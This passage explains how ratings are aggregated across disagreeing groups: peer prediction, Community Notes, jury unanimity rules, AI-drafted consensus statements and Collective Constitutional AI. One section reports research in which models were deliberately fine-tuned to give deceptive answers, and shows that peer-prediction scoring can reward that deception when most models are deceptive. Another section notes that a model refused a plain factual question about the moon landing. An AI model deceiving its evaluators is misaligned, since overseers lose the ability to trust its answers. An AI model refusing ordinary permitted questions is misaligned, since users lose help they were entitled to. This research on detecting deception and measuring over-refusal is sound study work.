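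The payment must also outweigh the rater's interest in the verdict. When the opposing camp is fully honest, a rater earns 0.18 of the payment for a match per answer by answering honestly and nothing by following slant. If voting by slant is worth $1 per answer to a committed partisan, a match must pay more than $5.56 ($1 ÷ 0.18) to make honesty the better choice.

The score also can't distinguish partisanship from honest disagreement. Camps that hold opposite values and sincerely approve opposite answers also score −0.50. Cross-camp pairing is therefore much better suited to questions that mean the same thing to both camps, such as whether a source supports a claim, than to questions like whether an answer about abortion is fair.

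### Shared shortcuts and spot checks

Raters can use the slant in the example as a shortcut, since everyone can see it without reading carefully. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that such shortcuts are common. For instance, students who grade each other's essays can notice length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. If they all grade on length, their grades will agree even though nobody has judged the argument.

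Gao and colleagues proved that this problem is unavoidable for any scheme that uses only raters' reports, without advance information about how their opinions are distributed. Such a scheme cannot distinguish the information it is meant to collect from a cue that raters happen to share, so it cannot guarantee that careful, honest rating earns the most. In the example, even raters who judged soundness correctly 95% of the time would earn 0.405, less than the 0.50 for following a common slant. Shnayder and colleagues accept this limitation. Their mechanism is safe from a shortcut if honest reports on the intended question earn more than the shortcut could.

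One remedy is to have trusted evaluators check some of the items and reward raters for agreeing with them. On the unchecked items, a mixed scheme uses peer prediction, while a simpler scheme pays a flat amount. Gao and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the simpler scheme gives a stronger guarantee with fewer checks. This held for every peer-prediction method they knew of that could be used in the mixed scheme.

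In the example, suppose the evaluator is always right and the effort of careful reading is equivalent to losing 0.03 per answer. A careful rater matches the evaluator 80% of the time, while a rater who follows slant matches 50% of the time. Under the simpler scheme, a rater does better by reading carefully if the evaluator checks more than 10% of answers, whatever the other raters do. Under the mixed scheme, peer prediction still rewards raters for following a common slant on every unchecked answer, so raters do better if they all read carefully than if they all follow the slant only when the evaluator checks more than 56%.

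Dasgupta and Ghosh were more optimistic about peer prediction. They considered random checks too wasteful at scale, and proved that even a tiny chance of being compared with a trusted rater stops universal guessing from being an equilibrium. But their model doesn't include a shortcut that raters can share. Guessing earns nothing from anyone, so a small reward for effort is enough to change behavior. Raters who follow a shared slant earn 0.50 from each other, so they have much more to lose by stopping.

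As with outside fact-checkers, whoever picks the evaluators would gain some control over the verdicts, because raters would have a reason to guess what the evaluators think.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues list three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of the successful studies offered many possible answers, which made collusion harder. Gao and colleagues also report that the simpler spot-check scheme, which they helped design, worked well over three years in a large university class. These results concern effort and collusion, so they don't show how much payment would overcome political loyalty.

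### Using peer prediction to score language models

Language models can also act as the raters or as the subjects of the scoring. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train models when no reliable judge is available. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The answer that it read earns

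log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

For example, if reading the answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 20%, the answer's score is log 2 = 0.69. If the estimate falls to 5%, the score is −0.69. The rationale is that a well-informed answer helps predict both correct answers and other models' mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, with models ranging from 135 million to 405 billion parameters. In the training experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, one high-scoring and one low-scoring in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on direct quality ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

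Weak experts were surprisingly good at detecting deception. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models five to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself and has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer distorts its forecast more and receives a lower score.

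The scores predicted correctness much less reliably. With an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. When the same 7-billion-parameter model judged answers directly, the correlation was 0.24. Results also varied widely by subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Political questions are probably more like the humanities than mathematics.

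The method could also reward deception when enough of the models were deceptive. In a group of four models, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored deceptive answers higher than honest ones when two or more of the models were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work on newer ones.

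Qiu and colleagues also extended the theory to raters with different worldviews. They proved that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the pools of participants and experts are large enough and both are representative samples of the same population. The more beliefs differ, the larger the pools must be. This result is the most relevant to opposing camps, but it doesn't cover collusion. It also only addresses whether participants report what they believe, so two camps could both be honest and still disagree about every answer.

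### Asking whether two answers share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, used a simpler question. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether two responses appeared to come from the same source, such as two summaries of one article. The score is

share of same-source pairs recognized + share of different-source pairs recognized − 1

If the model correctly identifies 85% of the same-source pairs and 70% of the different-source pairs, the score is 0.55. As in Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, responses earn credit only for being more similar on the same item than on different items.

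The researchers generated responses with about 30 strategies for each of ten datasets covering translation, summarization and peer review. Some strategies followed the source faithfully, while others distorted it or made little effort. They tested whether a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a faithful response paired with a distorted or lazy one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method averaged 0.73. The same model averaged 0.66 when it judged quality directly, even though it could see the source. On one summarization dataset, disguises such as changing letter case or inserting patterns lowered the method's result from 0.77 to 0.71 at worst, and the direct judge's to 0.54.

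On peer reviews of scientific papers, the method scored only 0.54. Reviews that misrepresented a paper's results averaged 0.893, almost the same as the 0.901 for faithful reviews. On news articles, summaries that added conspiracy theories scored 0.623, close to the 0.636 for summaries written by people. A false response can share many details with an accurate one. Robertson and Koyejo say that their method measures information shared with peers, not correctness, and they did not test models that add irrelevant details to increase the overlap.

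### Replacing peers with repeated runs

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, September 2026) removes the need for peers by comparing a model with itself. This works because a model can attempt the same task repeatedly without remembering earlier attempts. A critic decides which answers count as the same. In one version, the model answers a task twice and earns −1 if the answers differ. If they match, it answers randomly drawn new tasks until one of its answers matches the original, and earns the number of new tasks minus 1. Rare answers take longer to recur by chance, so a model earns more for giving specific answers consistently.

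Robertson proved that honest reporting, combined with a critic that loses no relevant information, is an equilibrium and gives the highest expected score. The article is theoretical and contains no experiments with models. The number of runs has no upper limit, although the average is modest. The model must not adapt to earlier runs, a condition human raters could hardly meet.

The method doesn't solve the problem of slant. In the pool used for the pairing example, an honest model that is right 80% of the time would match itself on 68% of answers. A chance match would take two new tasks on average, so the model would earn 0.68 × 1 − 0.32 × 1 = 0.36. A model that approved whatever favored camp A would always match itself and earn 1. The score measures how much information a report gives about the task, and slant is a feature of the task, so the score wouldn't penalize a consistent partisan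 unless a peer came from the other camp.

### What better incentives can do for coverage

Careful ratings can raise both coverage and precision. Suppose one rater from each camp judges every answer in a pool where half the answers are sound, and an answer gets a verdict only when the two raters agree. If both raters are careless and right 60% of the time, coverage is 52% and precision is 69%. If payment makes them careful enough to be right 80% of the time, coverage rises to 68% and precision to 94%. These figures assume the raters make errors independently, and the gain disappears if the payment leads both raters to use the same shortcut.

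Peer prediction could also encourage people to rate items that may never get a verdict because, unlike X's match rate, it can give credit for any item that two people rate.

But raters who can choose their items would still prefer easy ones. If careful reading makes raters only 60% accurate on hard answers, two honest raters earn 0.02 per answer, compared with 0.18 at 80% accuracy. The designer would have to assign items or pay more for the hard ones. Paying more is complicated because Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee assumes that raters can't tell items apart in advance.

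None of these methods produces a verdict when honest camps disagree. If camp A sincerely approves 90% of a set of contested answers and camp B sincerely approves 10%, and their judgments are otherwise independent, two raters, one from each camp, will agree on only 18% of them. More effort won't raise that rate if the difference comes from values. Payment could raise coverage on these answers only by leading some raters to report a view they don't hold.

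## Juries: what unanimity does to errors and deadlock

Raters on Community Notes and in most peer-prediction schemes work alone, so they have little chance to change each other's minds. Jurors hear the same evidence and discuss it before they vote. Povilonis (2026), in *Nonunanimous Acquittals*, reports that 49 US states require a unanimous jury both to convict and to acquit in serious criminal cases. When a jury cannot agree (a hung jury), the judge declares a mistrial, and prosecutors may try the defendant again.

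A hung jury is equivalent to an item with no verdict, so a jury system's coverage is the share of jury trials that end in a verdict. Unanimity is stricter than a cross-group agreement rule, because one juror from any group can block a verdict. It is also much older, and was settled law by the later 14th century, according to *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (2005).

### Condorcet's jury theorem

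In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a group judges better than its members. Suppose an odd number of jurors, n, choose between two answers, each juror is right with probability p, and they err independently. The chance that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k jurors out of n. If p is above 0.5, P(n) rises toward 1 as the jury grows. If p is below 0.5, it falls toward 0. With p at 0.8, a majority of three jurors is right 90% of the time and a majority of 11 is right 99% of the time. With p at 0.4, the figures are 35% and 25%.

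Independence means that one juror's mistake doesn't make another juror's mistake more likely. Jurors who all believe the same lying witness aren't independent, so adding more of them helps much less.

The theorem is about majority votes. The table shows how 12 independent jurors, each right 80% of the time, perform under stricter rules that apply equally to conviction and acquittal.

| Votes needed for a verdict | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
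|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 98.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 10 of 12 | 55.8% | 0.0005% | 44.2% |
| 12 of 12 | 6.9% | 0.0000004% | 93.1% |

If 12 jurors each have an independent 80% chance of being right, all 12 are right in 0.8¹², or 6.9%, of trials, and all 12 are wrong in 0.2¹², or about four in a billion. Requiring unanimity therefore makes verdicts almost perfectly precise, but it leaves 93% of trials without a verdict.

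### How often real juries deadlock

Real juries deadlock far less often. Luppi and Parisi's *Jury Size and the Hung-Jury Paradox* (2013) cites a rate of 5.5% from a study of 3,500 criminal cases in the 1950s. For more recent decades, it cites rates of about 6.2% in state courts and 2% to 3% in federal courts, from *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002). The state data covered 30 courts between 1996 and 1998, according to the National Center for State Courts' *A Profile of Hung Juries*.

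To deadlock only 6% of the time, 12 independent jurors would each have to be right about 99.5% of the time. If jurors were independent, cutting a jury from 12 people to six would also roughly halve the deadlock rate, to about 3%. Many states made that cut for some trials after the Supreme Court allowed it in 1970, but Luppi and Parisi found no corresponding fall in hung juries, which is another reason to doubt that jurors are independent.

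### What closes the gap

Shared evidence explains part of the difference. Clear evidence will convince nearly every juror, and misleading evidence may fool nearly all of them. At the extreme, suppose the evidence points the right way in 80% of trials and all 12 jurors always follow it. Each juror is still right 80% of the time and the jury never deadlocks, but 20% of its verdicts are wrong. Consistent with this explanation, the National Center for State Courts' *Hung Juries Are They a Problem* identifies ambiguous evidence as one of the three factors most closely related to deadlock, along with poor group dynamics and jurors' views about fairness.

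Jury selection can also remove disagreement before the trial starts, and unanimity can protect a group only if some of its members are on the jury. Povilonis recounts that Mississippi prosecutors tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same crime, and that he spent two decades in prison although no conviction survived. According to the Supreme Court's 2019 opinion, the prosecution struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors it could have struck. The four juries with one Black juror or none convicted Flowers, while the two with three and five Black jurors deadlocked. The trials also differed in other ways, so this pattern doesn't prove that the juries' racial makeup decided the results.

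Some jurors also change their minds during deliberation. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans analyzed questionnaires from 3,497 jurors in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. About 24% said they had done so, or nearly three people on a jury of 12. When the first vote was closely split, 80% of juries still reached a verdict.

Some jurors, however, voted for a verdict they would not have chosen. The questionnaire asked jurors what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". Depending on how the researchers defined the jury's verdict, 38% to 54% of juries had at least one member who privately disagreed with it. On the narrowest definition, 351 jurors disagreed with their majority. Of these, 82 held out and hung the jury, and the other 269 (77%) voted with the majority. Among these 351 jurors, 35% of those who favored acquittal held out, compared with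 12.5% of those who favored conviction.

These figures may overstate compliance, because some jurors may have reported the opinion they held before deliberating. More than 40% of the dissenters who went along said they had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about a quarter of other jurors, so discussion had persuaded at least some of them. But these dissenters were also more likely to say they had too little time to express their views.

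On 46% to 62% of juries, nobody reported a private disagreement. That is far above the 7% expected from 12 independent jurors, so shared evidence and persuasion probably explain much of the agreement. Compliance explains much of the rest. If every private dissenter had held out, 38% to 54% of the juries would have deadlocked.

Judges can add to the pressure by telling a jury that reports it is stuck to keep trying, an instruction US lawyers call an Allen charge. In the 1896 case behind the name, the judge suggested that jurors in the minority consider whether to doubt their own judgment.

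### Why larger juries may agree more easily

Luppi and Parisi show how conformity could cancel the effect of jury size. In their model, jurors vote in turn, and each gives some weight to the votes already cast:

chance of voting correctly = a × p + (1 − a) × share of earlier votes that were correct

Here a is the juror's confidence in their own judgment. With p at 0.8 and a at 0.5, a juror votes correctly 90% of the time after two correct votes, but only 40% of the time after two wrong ones. Unanimity can become easier to reach as the jury grows, even though a larger jury has more potential dissenters, because later jurors in the model trust themselves less and are more likely to join an existing majority.

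Luppi and Parisi find it reassuring that their simulated juries converge on the right verdict much more often than the wrong one. But the ratio of right to wrong verdicts would be far higher if jurors were independent, because they would almost never all agree on a wrong verdict. If 11 jurors copied the first, coverage would be 100%, but precision would fall to 80%, the first juror's accuracy.

Distinct subgroups slow this process because their members reinforce each other's confidence. The questionnaires fit that prediction, since juries that reached a verdict despite private dissent most often had only one dissenter, while half of the hung juries had three or more. A subgroup with several members on a panel is therefore harder to pressure into agreement than a lone dissenter.

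### How unanimity could convict the innocent

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that jurors may also vote against their own judgment without any social pressure. Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each of 12 jurors forms a private impression that is right 80% of the time. The jurors cannot talk, and they want to convict only if guilt is at least 90% likely. Anything short of 12 votes to convict counts as an acquittal.

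1. A juror's vote changes the result only if the other 11 all vote to convict. Otherwise the defendant goes free whatever the juror does.
2. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent should therefore ask what 11 votes to convict would mean. If the others vote honestly, there are 11 impressions of guilt against one of innocence. Each impression of guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by four, and the juror's own impression cancels one of them, so the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.
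3. The juror should therefore vote to convict, despite having thought the defendant innocent.
4. If everyone always voted to convict, though, the other 11 votes would contain no information, and the juror should go back to relying on their own impression. The equilibrium lies in between. Jurors with an impression of guilt always vote to convict, and those with an impression of innocence do so 58% of the time.

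This jury convicts 0.7% of innocent defendants and acquits 65% of guilty ones. If conviction needed only seven votes, jurors would have no reason to vote dishonestly, because a juror's vote would be decisive only when the others were almost evenly divided. The jury would then convict only 0.4% of innocent defendants and acquit only 1.9% of guilty ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also proved that as juries grow, the chance of error approaches zero under other rules that require a fixed share of votes, but not under unanimity.

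A cross-group agreement rule could create a similar incentive. If a note needs approval from both camps, camp B's ratings affect the outcome only when camp A approves. A member of camp B who regards that approval as good evidence for the note might approve it despite private doubts. This reasoning fails if camp A approves everything that favors its side, because its approval is then not good evidence.

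### Mistrials, straw polls and a laboratory test

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997, published in a journal in 2000) defends unanimity by changing two assumptions. The first change allows mistrials. If acquittal also requires 12 votes, a juror can be decisive when the other 11 all vote to acquit, as well as when they all vote to convict. In the example, a juror with an impression of innocence is about four times as likely to face 11 honest votes to acquit as 11 honest votes to convict. A dishonest vote to convict would therefore turn a correct acquittal into a mistrial much more often than it would turn a mistrial into a correct conviction.

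Coughlan found that honest voting is then an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity produces fewer trial errors than any other rule. In the example, however, reaching a verdict would take about 15 trials on average. Prosecutors retry only a small percentage of mistrials, according to Luppi and Parisi, so a hung jury often amounts to an acquittal, which is closer to what Feddersen and Pesendorfer assumed.

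Coughlan's other change was to let jurors communicate. Suppose the 12 jurors in the example take a non-binding straw poll, report their impressions honestly, and all vote to convict if at least seven think the defendant guilty. Every verdict is then unanimous, and about 99% are right. If they all copied the first juror instead, every verdict would still be unanimous, but only 80% would be right. Unanimity alone therefore can't show whether discussion has pooled information or produced compliance.

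Honest straw polls depend on jurors wanting the same thing. A juror who would convict on weaker evidence than the others has a reason to exaggerate, and members of opposing camps may have a stronger one. Feddersen later said, in Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published a laboratory test of these theories in 2000. Groups of three or six students had to decide which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each student privately saw one ball, whose color matched the jar 70% of the time. One jar stood for guilt, and some groups could choose it only by a unanimous vote. The table shows how often students whose ball pointed to innocence voted to convict when their group held no straw poll first.

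| Group size | Predicted by the theory | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 31% | 36% |
| Six | 65% | 48% |

Many students voted against their own information, and they did so more often in larger groups, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts. But the difference between group sizes was smaller than predicted. If everyone votes independently at the predicted rates, wrongful convictions rise from 14% with three people to 19% with six, whereas at the observed rates they fall from 17% to 7%. When groups held a straw poll first, most students reported their information honestly. But nobody in the experiment had a political reason to prefer one jar.

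### Juries with equal numbers from two groups

From the 14th century until 1870, a foreigner on trial under English law could usually ask for a jury of six foreigners and six English people, known as a jury *de medietate linguae* ("of half tongue"). The rule helped reassure foreign merchants that they would get a fair hearing. Because a criminal verdict had to be unanimous, neither half could convict alone. The foreign jurors did not have to come from the defendant's own country, so the rule only roughly matched jurors to the groups in a dispute.

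Ordinary unanimity gives a minority no such guarantee. If foreigners make up 5% of the people eligible for jury service, 54% of randomly drawn 12-person juries will include no foreigners (0.95¹²).

Legal historians have traced the statutes on mixed juries and described individual trials, but there appears to be no systematic record of how often these juries deadlocked or reached the wrong verdict. Even a low deadlock rate would be hard to interpret because, as Povilonis notes, judges sometimes shut juries in unheated rooms without food or drink until they agreed.

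A balanced panel could also make it safer to accept a few dissenting votes. Oregon already counts a 10–2 or 11–1 vote for acquittal as final. Povilonis argues that other states should do something similar, because the burden of proof is on the prosecution. For the independent jurors in the first table, requiring 10 votes instead of 12 would raise coverage from 7% to 56%, and about one verdict in 120,000 would be wrong.

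On an ordinary jury, though, a 10-vote rule lets the majority ignore two members of a minority group. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), which ended nonunanimous convictions, the Supreme Court traced Louisiana's original nonunanimous rule to an effort to make Black jurors' votes meaningless. On a jury with six members from each group, 10 votes must include at least four from each. A rating system could likewise balance its panels and tolerate one or two dissenters. This would stop a lone holdout from blocking a verdict, but it would not help when the two groups vote as opposing blocs.

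### Writing notes in pairs

*The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, based on Community Notes, on what happens when people write notes together across party lines before anyone rates them. The researchers recruited 432 Democrats and Republicans in the United States. Each participant first wrote a note alone on a political post, then discussed the post with a partner in an online chat and wrote a joint note. Some pairs shared a party and others did not, and only some participants were told their partner's party. Another 1,610 people, half Democrats and half Republicans, then rated the notes, as did three PhD students from outside the United States, who served as experts.

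The experts found the joint notes significantly more helpful than the individual ones. On posts from Republican accounts, mixed pairs improved their notes more than pairs of Republicans did. On posts from Democratic accounts, the pair's makeup made no significant difference. The gain from working together shrank when partners knew each other's party, both in the experts' ratings and in those of raters from both parties. In some pairs, the joint note was slightly worse than the individual ones.

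This suggests that people exchange information more readily when they don't know which side their partner is on. But everyone wrote alone first, and the joint task allowed 13 minutes instead of seven, so some of the improvement could come from a second attempt and more time. The researchers also discarded notes from pairs that failed to agree. The experiment therefore shows that successful collaboration can improve a note, but it doesn't show how often opposing partners agree or whether more of their notes would be approved by both sides.

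### AI-written group statements

Another approach is to have a language model draft a statement a divided group can accept. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues described an early example in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and divided them into small groups, whose members wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, drafted 16 statements, and a second model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each one. The system then combined these predictions to choose a statement.

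The way it combines them could change which draft it chooses. Suppose four members would rate one draft 6, 6, 6 and 2 out of 7, and another 5, 5, 4 and 4. Choosing by the average, which resembles a pooled vote, would favor the first draft (5 against 4.5). Choosing by the lowest score, which is closer to requiring unanimity, would favor the second (4 against 2). In a separate test, however, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in average or minimum agreement between these methods.

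Participants preferred the system's statements to those of models without the special training more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out someone's opinion, that person was more likely to dissent, so the statements depended on the members' opinions rather than being bland enough to please anyone.

A group can agree on a statement while the minority still considers the original question undecided. In the speed-limit example, two of the three people were mostly content with the existing limits and one wanted lower ones. The model's statement called the current limits appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement and more education about fuel efficiency and pollution. It included the dissenter's reasons but adopted the majority's position.

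Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues extended this work in 2024 with the Habermas Machine, a system that let members criticize a draft before the model revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their own positions also moved closer together, which did not happen in groups whose members exchanged opinions directly. This shift is better evidence of persuasion than a vote for a shared statement, although participants may have moved toward what they believed the majority thought. Policy questions like these have no answer key, so the experiments can't show whether the groups became more accurate.

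A platform that lets raters discuss an item could reduce compliance by asking for their verdicts privately afterwards and applying the agreement rule only to those. This could greatly reduce coverage. If the courts that Waters and Hans studied had required private unanimity, only 46% to 62% of the trials would have ended in a verdict.

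## Ratings of AI answers by groups that disagree

Jurors decide one case at a time and can talk to each other, but a company that trains a language model needs many thousands of answers rated by people who never meet. The company usually merges their ratings without considering which group each rater belongs to.

### How standard training merges raters

The reward model, which scores answers during training, usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

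chance that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is X's score minus Y's. If 60% of raters prefer X, the best-fitting d is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Halpern and colleagues point out that this approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared opinion.

Suppose 60 raters from camp A and 40 from camp B compare two answers, X and Y, to each of two prompts. On the first prompt, 54 members of camp A and six of camp B prefer X. On the second, 36 members of camp A and 24 of camp B prefer X. X has 60% support both times, so it gets the same log-odds advantage of 0.41. A rule that required a majority in each camp would choose X on the second prompt, where 60% of each camp prefers it, but would give no verdict on the first, where 90% of camp A but only 15% of camp B prefers it.

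Developers would need different data to apply a rule that requires agreement across disagreeing groups. Two public datasets, Anthropic's HH and the more demographically varied PRISM, contain 169,352 and 27,172 comparisons, but only one person rated each prompt, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). Developers can't tell from one rating whether the other group would have agreed.

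Developers would also have to decide whether agreement means that both groups prefer the same answer or that both approve of it. Both groups can prefer answer X to answer Y and still find X unacceptable. The two best-known formulas for cross-group agreement are based on approval.

### Two formulas for approval across groups

Polis and Remesh are online platforms on which people vote on each other's statements. Polis informed ridesharing policy in Taiwan, and the United Nations used Remesh for peacebuilding in Libya. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, compare how they score a statement:

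- Polis score = approval rate in group 1 × approval rate in group 2 × … (one term for each group)
- Remesh score = the lowest approval rate in any group

Polis infers the groups from people's votes, while Remesh usually starts with known groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians.

The formulas can favor different statements. In an example from Blair and colleagues, one group has 70 people and the other has 30, and each of two statements gets 60 approvals.

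| | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the larger group | 42 of 70 (60%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| Approval in the smaller group | 18 of 30 (60%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Polis score | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Remesh score | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Remesh ranks the first statement higher, and Polis ranks the second higher even though most of the larger group did not approve it. For a fixed number of approvers, the Remesh score is highest when the groups' approval rates are equal, and the Polis score is highest when each group has the same number of approvers. The basic Community Notes formula, which roughly averages the camps' approval rates, would also rank the second statement higher. With the baseline of 0.3 used earlier, the second statement's intercept would be (43% + 100%)/2 − 0.3 = 0.41, just enough for approval, and the first statement's would be 0.30. When groups are unequal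 in size, the choice of formula determines whether high approval in the smaller group can make up for low approval in the larger one.

The number of groups also affects the Polis score. A statement with 80% approval in every group scores 0.64 with two groups but 0.33 with five, so a fixed cut-off is stricter with more groups. The Remesh score is 0.80 in both cases.

### Scoring a statement across many divides

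Both platforms divide people in only one way, which can hide other disagreements, as trust in institutions did on Community Notes. Blair and colleagues instead use every statement to define a divide. To score a statement, they take each of the other statements in turn, split people into those who approve it and those who don't, and calculate the first statement's score across that split. The final score is the average over all the splits.

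They proved that a scoring method must have this form if it treats all voters alike, gives the same score when every voter is duplicated, and scores two combined sets of statements as the average of their separate scores, weighted by the number of statements in each.

One version of the method uses the lowest approval rate on each split. Another takes every pair of people who approve a statement and adds up the share of statements on which each pair disagrees. Blair and colleagues tested both on ballots from the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters could approve as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. The centrist François Bayrou had the highest approval, 47%, with supporters from across the political range. Both versions ranked him first, while the Polis formula ranked him 11th because of how its clustering happened to divide the voters.

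The Polis rankings were also less stable when votes were missing, and became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half of the possible votes were available. A typical Polis conversation has only about 15% of them. When the researchers simulated how Polis chooses which statements to show people, rankings based on very few votes tended to reverse the full-data ranking.

A drawback of averaging over many splits is that no single camp can veto a statement. Suppose two camps are the same size, and all of camp A but none of camp B approves a statement. Of ten other statements, one divides people by camp and nine divide them in unrelated ways. The lower of the two groups' approval rates is 0 on the split by camp and 50% on each of the other nine, so the statement's average score is 0.45. A statement that 44% of every group approves would score 0.44 and rank below the one that only camp A approves.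 A camp could also submit many near-copies of a statement to give one divide more weight. Blair and colleagues expect moderators to filter out off-topic statements, and suggest giving more weight to substantial ones. Their method is better than a fixed split at finding divides that nobody specified in advance, but it gives less protection to a camp that the designer already knows about.

### Anthropic's public constitution

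Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, teaches a model to choose between answers by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to supply the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

The 1,002 participants were representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography, except that the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfill,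 such as having the AI report illegal activity.

Polis's clustering method found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers accepted statements in order of Polis score, highest first, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The effective cut-off was a score of 0.723. Since no approval rate can exceed 100%, every accepted statement had an estimated approval of at least 72% in both groups.

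The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the 275 statements passed. Divisive statements were dropped and not replaced. The cut-off was based on the length of Anthropic's constitution, not on a judgment about how much agreement is enough, so a longer constitution would have let in more contested statements. The ranking may also have been unstable, because participants cast only 38,252 votes, about 14% of the possible votes on the 275 statements.

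Most statements were not very divisive. The median statement was about as divisive as one where 87.5% of participants vote one way, 12.5% vote the other, and nobody passes. But people can agree on a principle more easily than on what it requires. Nearly everyone can support "AI should be respectful" and still disagree about whether a particular answer on immigration is respectful. Huang and colleagues also didn't ask participants how to settle conflicts between principles, and left that to the model.

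Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from the company. The public constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and about half of the concepts in the two overlapped. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. It scored almost the same as the company's model on general knowledge (72.3% versus 72.4%) and math (85.6% versus 85.2%), and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness.

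On political questions from opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group than the standard model's answers were. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, probably as a result of its principles about impartiality. It was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the standard model refused to answer. If this explanation for the survey results is right, a principle that both groups accepted determined how the model handled questions on which they might have disagreed, although participants never voted on that behavior. The explanation is tentative because the researchers did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

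*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The Polis formula protects the smaller group more than majority rule would, since that group also had to approve every principle by a wide margin. But the formula protects only minorities that form a group of their own. If 10% of each group strongly opposes a statement and everyone else agrees with it, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the statement passes.

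### Later public-input projects

OpenAI has also asked the public how its models should behave. An early program funded 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, according to OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, an event notice. In a later project, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where values matter and ranked four answers to each. A separate model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

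OpenAI based its proposed changes only on preferences shared across the crowd. Its internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company did not test whether opposing camps agreed, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched their views.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published criteria for good answers to 986 prompts, which the same participants wrote and rated. The criteria come in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for instance, one criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another called for Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives.

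In a follow-up test, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Scores based on either version predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time and matched the crowd's combined ordering about 75% of the time. Removing the conflicts made almost no difference to these results. But both measures average over all the raters, so they can't show whether the core version suits a minority less well.

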